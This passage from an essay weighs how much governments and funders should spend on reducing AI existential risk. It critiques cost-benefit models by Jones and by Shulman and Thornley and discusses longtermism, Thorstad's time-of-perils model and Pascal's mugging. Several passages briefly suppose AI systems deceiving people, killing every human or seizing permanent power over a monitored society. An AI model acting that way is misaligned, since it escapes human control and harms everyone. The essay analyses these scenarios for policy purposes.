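| Baseline: 1% risk, ten years away | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
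| The risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |

He also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random from between 0 and 2 percent and varying the other main assumptions as widely. The best level of spending in each run averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so there isn't necessarily a one-in-three chance that spending would be wasted. The 8.1 percent average also isn't the best choice for a government that doesn't know which run's assumptions are true. To find the best choice, Jones would have to test each level of spending against all the runs together.

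The best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar would do more good if consumed. As a quick test, Jones multiplies the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years (10), and what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). The result is 3, and spending is worthwhile only if the result is above 1. In August 2025 slides, Jones notes that it falls below 1 if either the risk or the effectiveness of spending is a fifth as large. It also falls below 1 if the risk is 0.1 percent.

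When Jones published the model as a chapter in Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), he kept his main claim that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. He now writes, however, that the danger may come in "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. Gilson (2026) repeats the average of just over 8 percent and the zero result in about a third of the runs in an article for Stanford's business school.

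### Why 15.8 percent is too high

The baseline answer conflicts with the value of life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person, and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000 a person, and removing the entire risk would be worth $100,000. Using consumption per person instead of GDP lowers the cost to about $88,000, which is still far more than the reduction is worth.

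The error seems to arise because the model counts ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but compares the value of a life with one year's consumption, as if people made the sacrifice for only a year. If both cover the same ten years, the result of Jones's quick test drops from 3 to 0.3, and the best level of spending at his baseline is zero. The simulations use the same model, so their average is also too high. The same correction reduces the rough 1.8 percent to 0.18 percent of GDP a year, or about $55 billion.

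This doesn't defeat the general argument. At the 5 percent risk that the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey, optimal spending in the corrected model is still about 8 percent of GDP a year. In Jones's baseline, cutting the risk by a quarter of a percentage point takes nearly $29 trillion, which is very pessimistic. The baseline also assumes that the thousandth billion dollars reduces risk almost as much as the first, whereas a real government would start with the cheapest and most promising work. Jones told Gilson that he can't say what the right number is, only that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim could still be true, but budgets shouldn't be based on the percentages in his table.

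### Shulman and Thornley's programme

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley do the sum differently. They propose a specific programme and ask whether it would pass the test that US agencies apply to road safety. They count any event that kills at least 5 billion people as a global catastrophe, and they take most of their risk figures from Toby Ord. Over the next century, these are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

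1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17 percent.

A 17 percent chance of catastrophe over ten decades, spread evenly, is about 1.85 percent a decade, after accounting for the chance of surviving the earlier decades. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a population of at most 9 billion, so each American's risk of dying in one is at least 5/9 × 1.85 percent, or 1.03 percent. Allowing for people who would die of something else first lowers the estimate to about 1 percent over the next decade, roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

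Their programme includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit with deliberately cautious figures:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
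2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes ten years from now and the government discounts it at 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The programme passes a cost-benefit test even if they count only the $517 billion in benefits to Americans already alive. They think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

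The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is an assumption. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that all fit the present evidence and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar. The cut would remove about 5 percent of the risk they start with. If that risk were smaller, the same cut would be a larger share of it and much harder to achieve. They also assume about 20 times as much protection per dollar as Jones does, although their programme covers three dangers and his covers one.

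Their result is also of little use for judging AI spending in particular, because AI safety and governance would take at most $10 billion of the money. Nearly all the rest would go to preventing pandemics, which they argue would pay for itself even if it only prevented outbreaks like COVID-19. The AI spending has to be judged separately, and by their cautious figures, $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

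### Borrowed probabilities

Neither calculation produces a new estimate of the danger. Jones calls his 1 percent conservative because it is well below the survey medians. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI only a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.05 percent a decade, a twentieth of Jones's baseline. These forecasters would therefore consider even a tenth of his figure too high.

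In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also questions the survey evidence. Lashkari lists biases that might distort the answers and quotes a former president of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, who thought many of the questions were written from the doomers' perspective.

Ord's figure also creates a problem for Shulman and Thornley because it includes outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship, that might kill few people. Treating the whole 10 percent as a risk of 5 billion deaths overstates the number of lives that AI safety work would save. Their pandemic figure errs in the opposite direction because it leaves out plagues from which humanity would recover. They mention this omission but don't adjust the figure. They also admit that most of the danger from AI may come after the next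 decade.

### What the money would buy

How much spending reduces the risk is even less certain than the risk itself. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) asks how much risk reduction a dollar is supposed to buy, and adds that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse. If a programme has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is 0.002 points, a fifth of what its supporters hope for.

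Money may also be the wrong measure of the cost. Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Jones present the paper, writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically. In *I think we will be ok*, he says he thinks this won't happen because AI is too valuable. His first claim is too strong, because researchers can test for deception or improve security without stopping development. Lashkari makes the similar but more careful point that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. A government that adopted them would have to count the benefits people lose by waiting.

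Those benefits could be large, and people now alive would receive them. In his slides, Jones describes an earlier thought experiment in which AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. People for whom extra wealth soon loses its appeal would accept at most a 2 percent risk. If AI also halved the death rate by curing diseases such as cancer, even they would accept about 25 percent, because they are likely to die of other causes anyway. Someone who counts only living people can therefore support heavy spending on safety and still want to build the technology quickly.

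### Whether extinction is just 8 billion deaths

The $10 million figure comes from people thinking about car crashes and dangerous jobs. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that Jones must assume that the loss of everyone equals the sum of the individual losses. She agrees with him that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubts that governments value extinction this way in practice.

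Her test case is asteroids. By her estimate, the United States spent no more than $3 billion on planetary defence in the years after 2015, including a 2022 mission that knocked a harmless asteroid off course. She guesses that this halved the danger. Over ten years, that would have lowered the chance that an asteroid wipes out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points and saved about 4,000 lives in expectation. The spending was therefore roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the value Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

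Her calculation treats an asteroid big enough to destroy one city as if it would kill everyone in the country. Leaving out those smaller asteroids raises the figure to about $1.2 million a life, which is still very low. Low spending doesn't show that people care little about extinction. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9 percent of American adults opposed asteroid defence by NASA, and she suggests that voters may find it hard to judge whether spending on a tiny risk is adequate. Governments may also hope that another country will pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone.

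Countries could leave AI safety to one another in the same way. Shulman and Thornley see this as a reason to share costs. A $1 trillion programme that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone by their cautious estimates, but a group of countries could find it worthwhile.

The official value of life is also harder to apply when a single person faces a large risk. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk, because that is more than a year's income. Jones's model partly allows for this by making each further dollar of consumption hurt more to give up. The problem is smaller for a programme that lowers everyone's risk by a few thousandths of a percentage point, which is close to the kind of choice economists have measured. The official value is therefore a better guide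 to how much to spend on a limited safety programme than on preventing extinction.

### If the risk is ten or a hundred times smaller

In both calculations, what finally matters is how many percentage points of risk a programme removes for its cost. At $10 million a life for 340 million Americans, and with no discount for delay, these programmes would break even as follows:

| Programme | Cut in risk needed, in percentage points | Share of a 1% risk | Share of a 0.1% risk | Share of a 0.01% risk |
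|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.000003 | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| $10 billion | 0.0003 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| $100 billion | 0.003 | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
| $400 billion | 0.012 | 1.2% | 12% | Impossible |
| 1% of GDP for ten years, about $3.1 trillion | 0.09 | 9% | 91% | Impossible |

Jones's case for spending at least 1 percent of GDP fails if the risk is ten times smaller, because the money would have to remove 91 percent of the danger to be worth spending. Shulman and Thornley's whole programme would cost $400 billion. If it removes the same fraction of a risk ten times smaller than theirs, its benefit drops to about $65 billion on the cautious figures and $800 billion on the ones they prefer. If the risk is a hundred times smaller, the programme costs more than its benefit on both sets of figures, though the pandemic work might still pay for itself by preventing ordinary outbreaks.

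The case for spending billions of dollars on AI safety work is stronger. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, a $10 billion programme has to remove 0.3 percent of that risk to justify its cost, or about 1.5 percent using Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures. If the risk is 0.01 percent, the programme has to remove between 3 and 15 percent of it, and nobody has evidence that $10 billion would do that.

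A funder with $100 million needs to remove only 0.03 percent of the danger, even at the lowest risk in the table. A project could still accomplish nothing, and one that meets this threshold may save fewer lives than another use of the same money.

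## Decide whether future generations count

If we measure a catastrophe only by the deaths of people now alive, we leave out everyone who would have lived later. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority now. Longtermists usually argue that extinction would be far worse than 8 billion deaths because it would also prevent all later lives, so even a very small reduction in its probability could outweigh large benefits today.

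### The argument from future lives

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, but he saw a much bigger difference between the two wars, because only the second war would end a human history that might continue for another billion years.

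*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) estimates how many future lives are at stake. If a billion people can live on Earth at any time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ more lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, is then worth 100 million lives. Bostrom's proposed rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He doesn't treat it as absolute, since people have other moral aims.

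Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, compare work on existential risk with mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Their most cautious estimate of the number of future lives is 100 trillion. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches the same figure from a 0.1 percent chance that humanity lasts a billion years with 10 billion lives a century. Their calculation for AI then has three steps:

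1. The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century is 0.1 percent.
2. Spending $1 billion carefully would prevent 1 percent of those catastrophes, which cuts the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.
3. Multiplied by 100 trillion lives, that is a billion lives, or 100 for every $100.

They repeat the exercise for larger futures and other dangers:

| Expected future lives | Lives per $100, AI safety | Lives per $100, pandemic preparedness | Lives per $100, finding the remaining large asteroids |
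|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁴ (most cautious) | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

On the bottom row, only AI safety beats mosquito nets, but it also has the least evidence behind it. The 0.1 percent risk is modest, since even the superforecasters of 2022 gave 0.38 percent for extinction by AI. However, Greaves and MacAskill concede that they have no hard quantitative evidence on how much the money would achieve. They defend their conclusion by pointing to the size of the margin. If $1 billion prevented only 0.00025 percent of AI catastrophes instead of 1 percent, it would still do as much good as the nets.

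### Whether anyone loses by not existing

The main moral objection is that failing to create people wrongs no one. A couple who decide not to have a child don't harm that child, because the child never exists. Thorstad cites the philosophers Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for the related view that improving the lives of people who would otherwise not exist doesn't make the world better. On such "person-affecting" views, extinction is terrible for the 8 billion people it kills, but the 100 trillion people who would never be born add nothing to the loss.

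One longtermist answer is that people care about those lives once they think about them. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 survey in which 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked them to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they also had to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. These results show that opinions move easily, but they don't establish which opinion is right, because the prompts may have corrected an oversight or simply suggested an answer.

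Greaves and MacAskill have a better answer for some scenarios. If a superintelligent AI takes over, or a dictator uses one to make his rule permanent, a vast population may still exist afterwards, perhaps mostly digital minds. Preventing that outcome changes how well future beings live rather than whether any exist. A strict objector can reply that the two futures would contain different individuals, so neither is worse for anyone. Greaves and MacAskill find this implausible, because it would mean that a miserable future is no worse than a happy one with different people in it. They are persuasive about permanent tyranny, but their answer doesn't apply to Hubinger's scenario, in which every human dies, unless the machines left behind can themselves live well or badly.

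A funder could also compromise by counting each future life as a thousandth of a present one. On the most cautious estimate, AI safety work would then save the equivalent of 0.1 present lives per $100, still four times as many as mosquito nets. If each future life counted as a ten-thousandth, mosquito nets would save more per dollar.

Discounting by date has a much larger effect. If well-being counts for 1 percent less with each year of delay, a life 1,000 years from now is worth about 1/21,000 of a life today. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument, but they reply that almost all moral philosophers reject it. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley give the reason: the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. Economists are less united. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill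 cite, only 38 percent of experts on discounting agreed with giving future well-being full weight.

### How much the living would have to give up

With 100 trillion future lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Taken at face value, the argument would justify almost any sacrifice by the present generation to achieve that cut. Shulman and Thornley call this overshooting.

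Shulman and Thornley describe what a government that accepted the argument might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a very small existential risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents never leave and who train to restart civilization. To pay for such projects, it would have to raise taxes and cut medical care, pensions and parks, and its caution about new technology might deprive people of cures for diseases. Voters would soon remove this government, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that democracies can't base their policy on the argument.

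They also think that governments would lose little by using ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already supports the most promising work. They give the example of a plague with a 10 percent chance of escaping from a laboratory and a 10 percent chance of ending civilization if it does, for a total risk of 1 percent. If safer laboratories halved the chance of escape, the total risk would fall by half a percentage point. If better detection then halved the chance that an escaped plague ends civilization, the total would fall by only another quarter point. For projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges, governments could spend what citizens are willing to give. If each American gave $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

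The overshoot is a strong objection to using longtermism to set taxes, but a much weaker one to a private foundation using it to give away its own money. It doesn't prove that future lives lack value. The claim that little would be lost is also less certain for AI than for plagues. If the cheapest safety work fails and only a long, costly pause would help, a longtermist government and an ordinary one would make very different choices.

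### Thorstad's model

The standard case for longtermism, as Greaves and Tarsney summarize it in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, begins with the claim that new technologies have raised existential risk to worrying levels. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad accepts that claim and the value of future lives, but argues that the two together make preventing extinction less valuable than longtermists think.

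He starts with a simple model from Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this one and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*W* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + …

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *r*) gives the same series without its first term, so

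(1 − *r*)*W* = *W* − *v*(1 − *r*).

Rearranging gives

*W* = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

If the risk of extinction is 20 percent every century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, because humanity probably won't last long. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the future is worth 999 times as much as one century.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth this century plus everything after it, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. The gain is

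*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The risk cancels out. A project that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whatever the risk was:

| Risk in every century | Added chance of surviving this century | Value of surviving it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 50*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.02 points | 500*v* | 0.1*v* |

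When the risk is high, the project is more likely to save humanity, but humanity is also more likely to die out soon afterwards. If projects remove a fixed number of percentage points instead, pessimism makes them less valuable. Removing one point is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 2 percent and 0.05*v* when it is 20 percent.

The model also shows that two common longtermist beliefs, a high p(doom) and an enormous expected future, conflict unless the risk falls over time. With 10 billion lives a century, a constant 20 percent risk per century leaves an expected 40 billion future lives, not 100 trillion. To get 100 trillion, the risk would have to be about 0.01 percent a century.

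Thorstad checks whether more generous assumptions make reducing the risk more valuable. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth only half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the gain is 4.5*v*. Even cutting the risk by 90 percent in every future century, which nobody knows how to do, gains only 45*v*.

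These results refute the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, but they don't show that it is a poor use of money. If $1 billion removed 1 percent of all existential risk, the gain would be 0.01*v*, or 100 million lives if each century has 10 billion. That is 10 lives per $100, 400 times as many as mosquito nets save for the same money. Thorstad allows that benefits to living people alone may justify some projects.

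### The time of perils

Reducing risk this century is worth far more if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations pass through a "time of perils" between learning to destroy themselves and learning to prevent it. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century but 0.1 percent in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000*v* instead of 5*v*. Cutting the risk from 20 to 18 percent gains 0.02 × 1,000*v* = 20*v*, which is 200 times the earlier answer.

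Pessimism about this century now makes safety work more valuable. If the present risk were 2 percent, removing a tenth of it would gain 2*v* instead of 20*v*. The value of surviving this century no longer falls as today's risk rises, because a high risk today does not imply a high risk in later centuries.

The danger has to end soon and almost completely, however. These are Thorstad's results for removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk this century:

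| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

Someone who faces a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long life if they survive it, should do almost anything to reach Monday. If the same daily risk lasts all year, they will almost certainly die anyway and should make their remaining days as good as possible.

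One reason to expect safety is that humanity may grow wiser. Ord hopes that civilization will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or how far it would lower the risk. At least two countries already contain more than 15 percent of the world's people, and many have at least 5 percent. He therefore estimates that uniting all countries would make governments care at most 20 times as much about a global danger, which is too little to lower the risk by the required amount.

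Growing wealth might also reduce the risk. In a 2020 model, Aschenbrenner argued that as people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while most people who worry about AI and engineered plagues blame technology, and richer societies keep inventing more of it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but real countries would rather let others pay for it.

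Settling other planets would help protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 overall. A small colony on Mars would be poor protection from a hostile superintelligence on Earth.

The most important reason for AI doomers to think the dangerous period will be short is that an aligned superintelligence could end it. It might detect bioweapons, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a hostile rival. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote, citing Bostrom, but leaves it aside as too complex for one paper. That is a large gap in his case against people who expect superintelligence within decades. Greaves and MacAskill explain that a superintelligence's rule could last because it could copy itself without limit and monitor all of society. Whoever or whatever controlled it might hold power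 for as long as civilization exists.

But the same abilities would suit a permanent tyranny, so the AI's makers would have to get its goals right, and those goals would have to survive every redesign for thousands of years. If several powerful AIs competed instead, perhaps none would be strong enough to keep the peace, and their rivalry could prolong the danger. An aligned AI could end the time of perils, but nobody has shown that it probably would.

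Even a small chance that the risk will later fall sharply can make reducing it now much more valuable. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk falls from 20 to 0.1 percent after this century and a 90 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 0.10 × 20*v* + 0.90 × 0.1*v*, or about 2.1*v*, which is 21 times the value in Thorstad's simple model. Nearly all of that value comes from the unlikely case, so a funder who accepts this argument must also be comfortable relying on small chances of very large benefits.

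### Distant people and people harmed today

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object that longtermism lets distant, hypothetical people outrank those whom AI harms today. In *against longtermism* (2020), the blogger vmasrani made a related complaint that anyone can "squash funding for any charitable cause" by adjusting the numbers. The table of future lives supports this complaint, because moving from the most cautious estimate to the main one multiplies the value of safety work by 10 billion without any new evidence about whether the work succeeds.

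Longtermists can reply that a person's date of birth is as irrelevant as their nationality, and that someone killed by a plague in 2150 suffers no less than someone killed by one now. Greaves and MacAskill add that they are only making a comparison, not claiming that the benefits available today are small. The people AI harms today would also die in an extinction, so preventing one would protect them too.

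These replies don't fully answer the criticism. A woman rejected by a biased hiring program has a claim against the company that used it, even if someone else could do more good with the money. Thorstad notes that some people would find it wrong, not just ungenerous, to take money from problems such as racial injustice and poverty to help future people. His own model points towards helping people now, because if existential risk stays high, resources saved for later generations may never reach anyone.

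The criticism is strongest against a government that neglects duties to its citizens because of a guess about what will happen in the year 10,000. A foundation choosing its next grant usually has no such duties, so it can give future people some weight without wronging anyone. It should still show how its choice would change with a lower estimate of future lives.

### How much the worst-case-first view depends on this

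A funder can test that by leaving future people out. The table below assumes, like Greaves and MacAskill, that $1 billion removes 1 percent of the AI risk, and it counts only the 8 billion people now alive:

| Chance of extinction by AI this century | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure) | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 304,000 | $3,300 |
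| 5% (median AI researcher) | 4 million | $250 |
| 10% (Ord) | 8 million | $125 |

The figures somewhat overstate the case for safety work, because some of the estimates include outcomes other than extinction and many people now alive will die of other causes first. Even so, someone who accepts the median researcher's 5 percent can prefer AI safety to mosquito nets, which cost $4,000 per life saved, without relying on longtermism. At 0.1 percent, safety work costs $12,500 per life saved and beats nets only if future lives count. Including 100 trillion of them lowers the cost to $1.

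If $1 billion removes only 0.01 percent of the danger instead of 1 percent, every cost in the table rises a hundredfold, and the nets are the better buy for people now alive, even at Ord's 10 percent. The choice would then depend again on whether future generations count.

The worst-case-first view ranks extinction only against other AI problems, so it does not require safety work to do more good per dollar than mosquito nets. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, safety work passes a cost-benefit test in every row, so a government could rank it above many anti-fraud programmes without counting future generations. But Bostrom's stronger claim, that avoiding existential catastrophe should dominate all impartial giving, depends entirely on counting future generations. If existential risk is high today, the claim also depends on that risk soon becoming very low.

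## Choose a rule for tiny or unknown probabilities

Multiplying an outcome's value by its probability works well for risks like fraud and car crashes. It can lead to strange choices when the probability is tiny, and it can't be done when the probability is unknown. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A saves 1,000 lives for certain. Programme B lowers the chance that all eight billion people die by one in a million, which is worth 8,000 lives in expectation (0.000001 × 8 billion). A funder that maximises expected value will choose B, although there is a 99.9999 percent chance that B changes nothing and the 1,000 people die.

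### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells a story in which expected-value reasoning goes badly wrong. Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him with extra days of happy life. Pascal values the 10 livres in the wallet at one happy day, and he thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep his word. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which are worth 100 days in expectation. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

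A lower fixed probability wouldn't have protected Pascal, because the mugger could have raised the offer. Pascal's best defence is to lower his probability as the promises grow. He does this earlier in the story, when the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's value in cash and Pascal doubts that the mugger has that much money. If the probability falls at least as fast as the prize grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. But Pascal would need a reason to think it falls that fast for every prize.

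The argument also works without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, arguing that everyday actions have a minute chance of affecting humanity's survival. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives. If buying the pint cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰, it would save 10,000 of those lives in expectation.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any sure gain and any probability above zero, some finite prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure gain. Critics who call the worst-case-first view "Pascalian" accuse its supporters of fanaticism in this sense.

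### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks we should accept it. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life with malaria nets or pay for research that might let an unlimited number of minds live in the distant future. In his view, the research could be the better choice even with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success. Wilkinson himself finds this intuitively wrong, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

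Rejecting every long shot can also mean refusing a trade that looks like a good deal. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1 percent, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the prize in years is a 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, but the chance that the ticket works is below 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

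Someone who takes every deal is reckless, which is nearly what Wilkinson means by fanatical. Someone who stops at some point is timid, because they turn down an enormous increase in the prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before it, yet the last is no better than the first.

Timidity also has odd results. Suppose a funder is timid because it thinks there is a ceiling on how much value the universe can contain. If wonderful things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the universe may already be close to that ceiling. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then add almost no value, which Beckstead and Thomas find absurd.

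Wilkinson makes a related argument about the Indus Valley civilization, a Bronze Age society that archaeologists know little about. Suppose a funder judges its choices by the total value of everything that ever happens, and prefers a sure gain to a long shot. If the funder is uncertain enough about how well those ancient lives went, the long shot can give it at least as good a chance of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some. It should then switch to the long shot, even though it knows it would switch back to the sure gain whatever archaeologists discovered about the Indus Valley.

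These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome implications, but they haven't settled the matter. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds neither the distant galaxies argument nor the Indus Valley argument persuasive, because the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can consistently reject every fanatical gamble, but he would allow people to leave some long shots and sure gains unranked against each other. A funder can therefore refuse the mugger without being irrational, but it should expect whatever rule it uses instead to give strange answers in some cases.

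### Ignoring very small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that we treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the prize. One of his reasons is that we live only once and for a short time, so we can't keep repeating a long shot until it succeeds. Wilkinson replies that this may be a good reason for caution with our own lives, but that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if enough of them take good long shots, some will succeed.

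Supporters of thresholds disagree on the number. A summary of a Global Priorities Institute working paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen gives two historical proposals. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, because that is the chance of a 56-year-old dying on a given day, and most people ignore it. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton leaves the choice to each person, within reason.

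Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities causes problems when many small risks add up to a large one. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that crossing a British road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. If people ignored risks below 1 in 100,000, they would never need to look. But someone who crossed one road a day this way for 70 years would have about an 18 percent chance of serious injury. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar point about seatbelts. A seatbelt is very unlikely to matter on any one drive, but the lifetime odds of dying in a crash are about 1 in 100, so it makes sense to wear one as a general policy.

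The way people describe an event can also push it below the threshold. Kosonen points out that extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055 is far too unlikely to count, while extinction by a pandemic at some time this century is not. Anyone who divided extinction into enough dates and causes could put every case below the threshold and so ignore the whole risk.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who ignore a risk stop caring how likely or how bad it is. A funder that ignores risks below 1 in 100,000 would pay nothing to cut a 1 in 200,000 chance of extinction to 1 in 200 billion. It would also treat a 1 in 200,000 chance of losing one city the same as an equal chance of losing everyone.

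Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, in which people ignore the very best and very worst ends of the range of outcomes except to break ties. Dividing an outcome into smaller pieces no longer changes the answer, but Beckstead and Thomas still consider the rule far too timid. It is also little help to someone who wants to ignore extinction. Kosonen argues that extinction isn't at the extreme end of the range, because a future with so much suffering that it is worse than extinction is likely enough to count.

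### The chance of a catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

The chance that AI causes a catastrophe is very different from the chance that one donor's money prevents it. Critics who call AI safety Pascalian often don't say which of these they mean.

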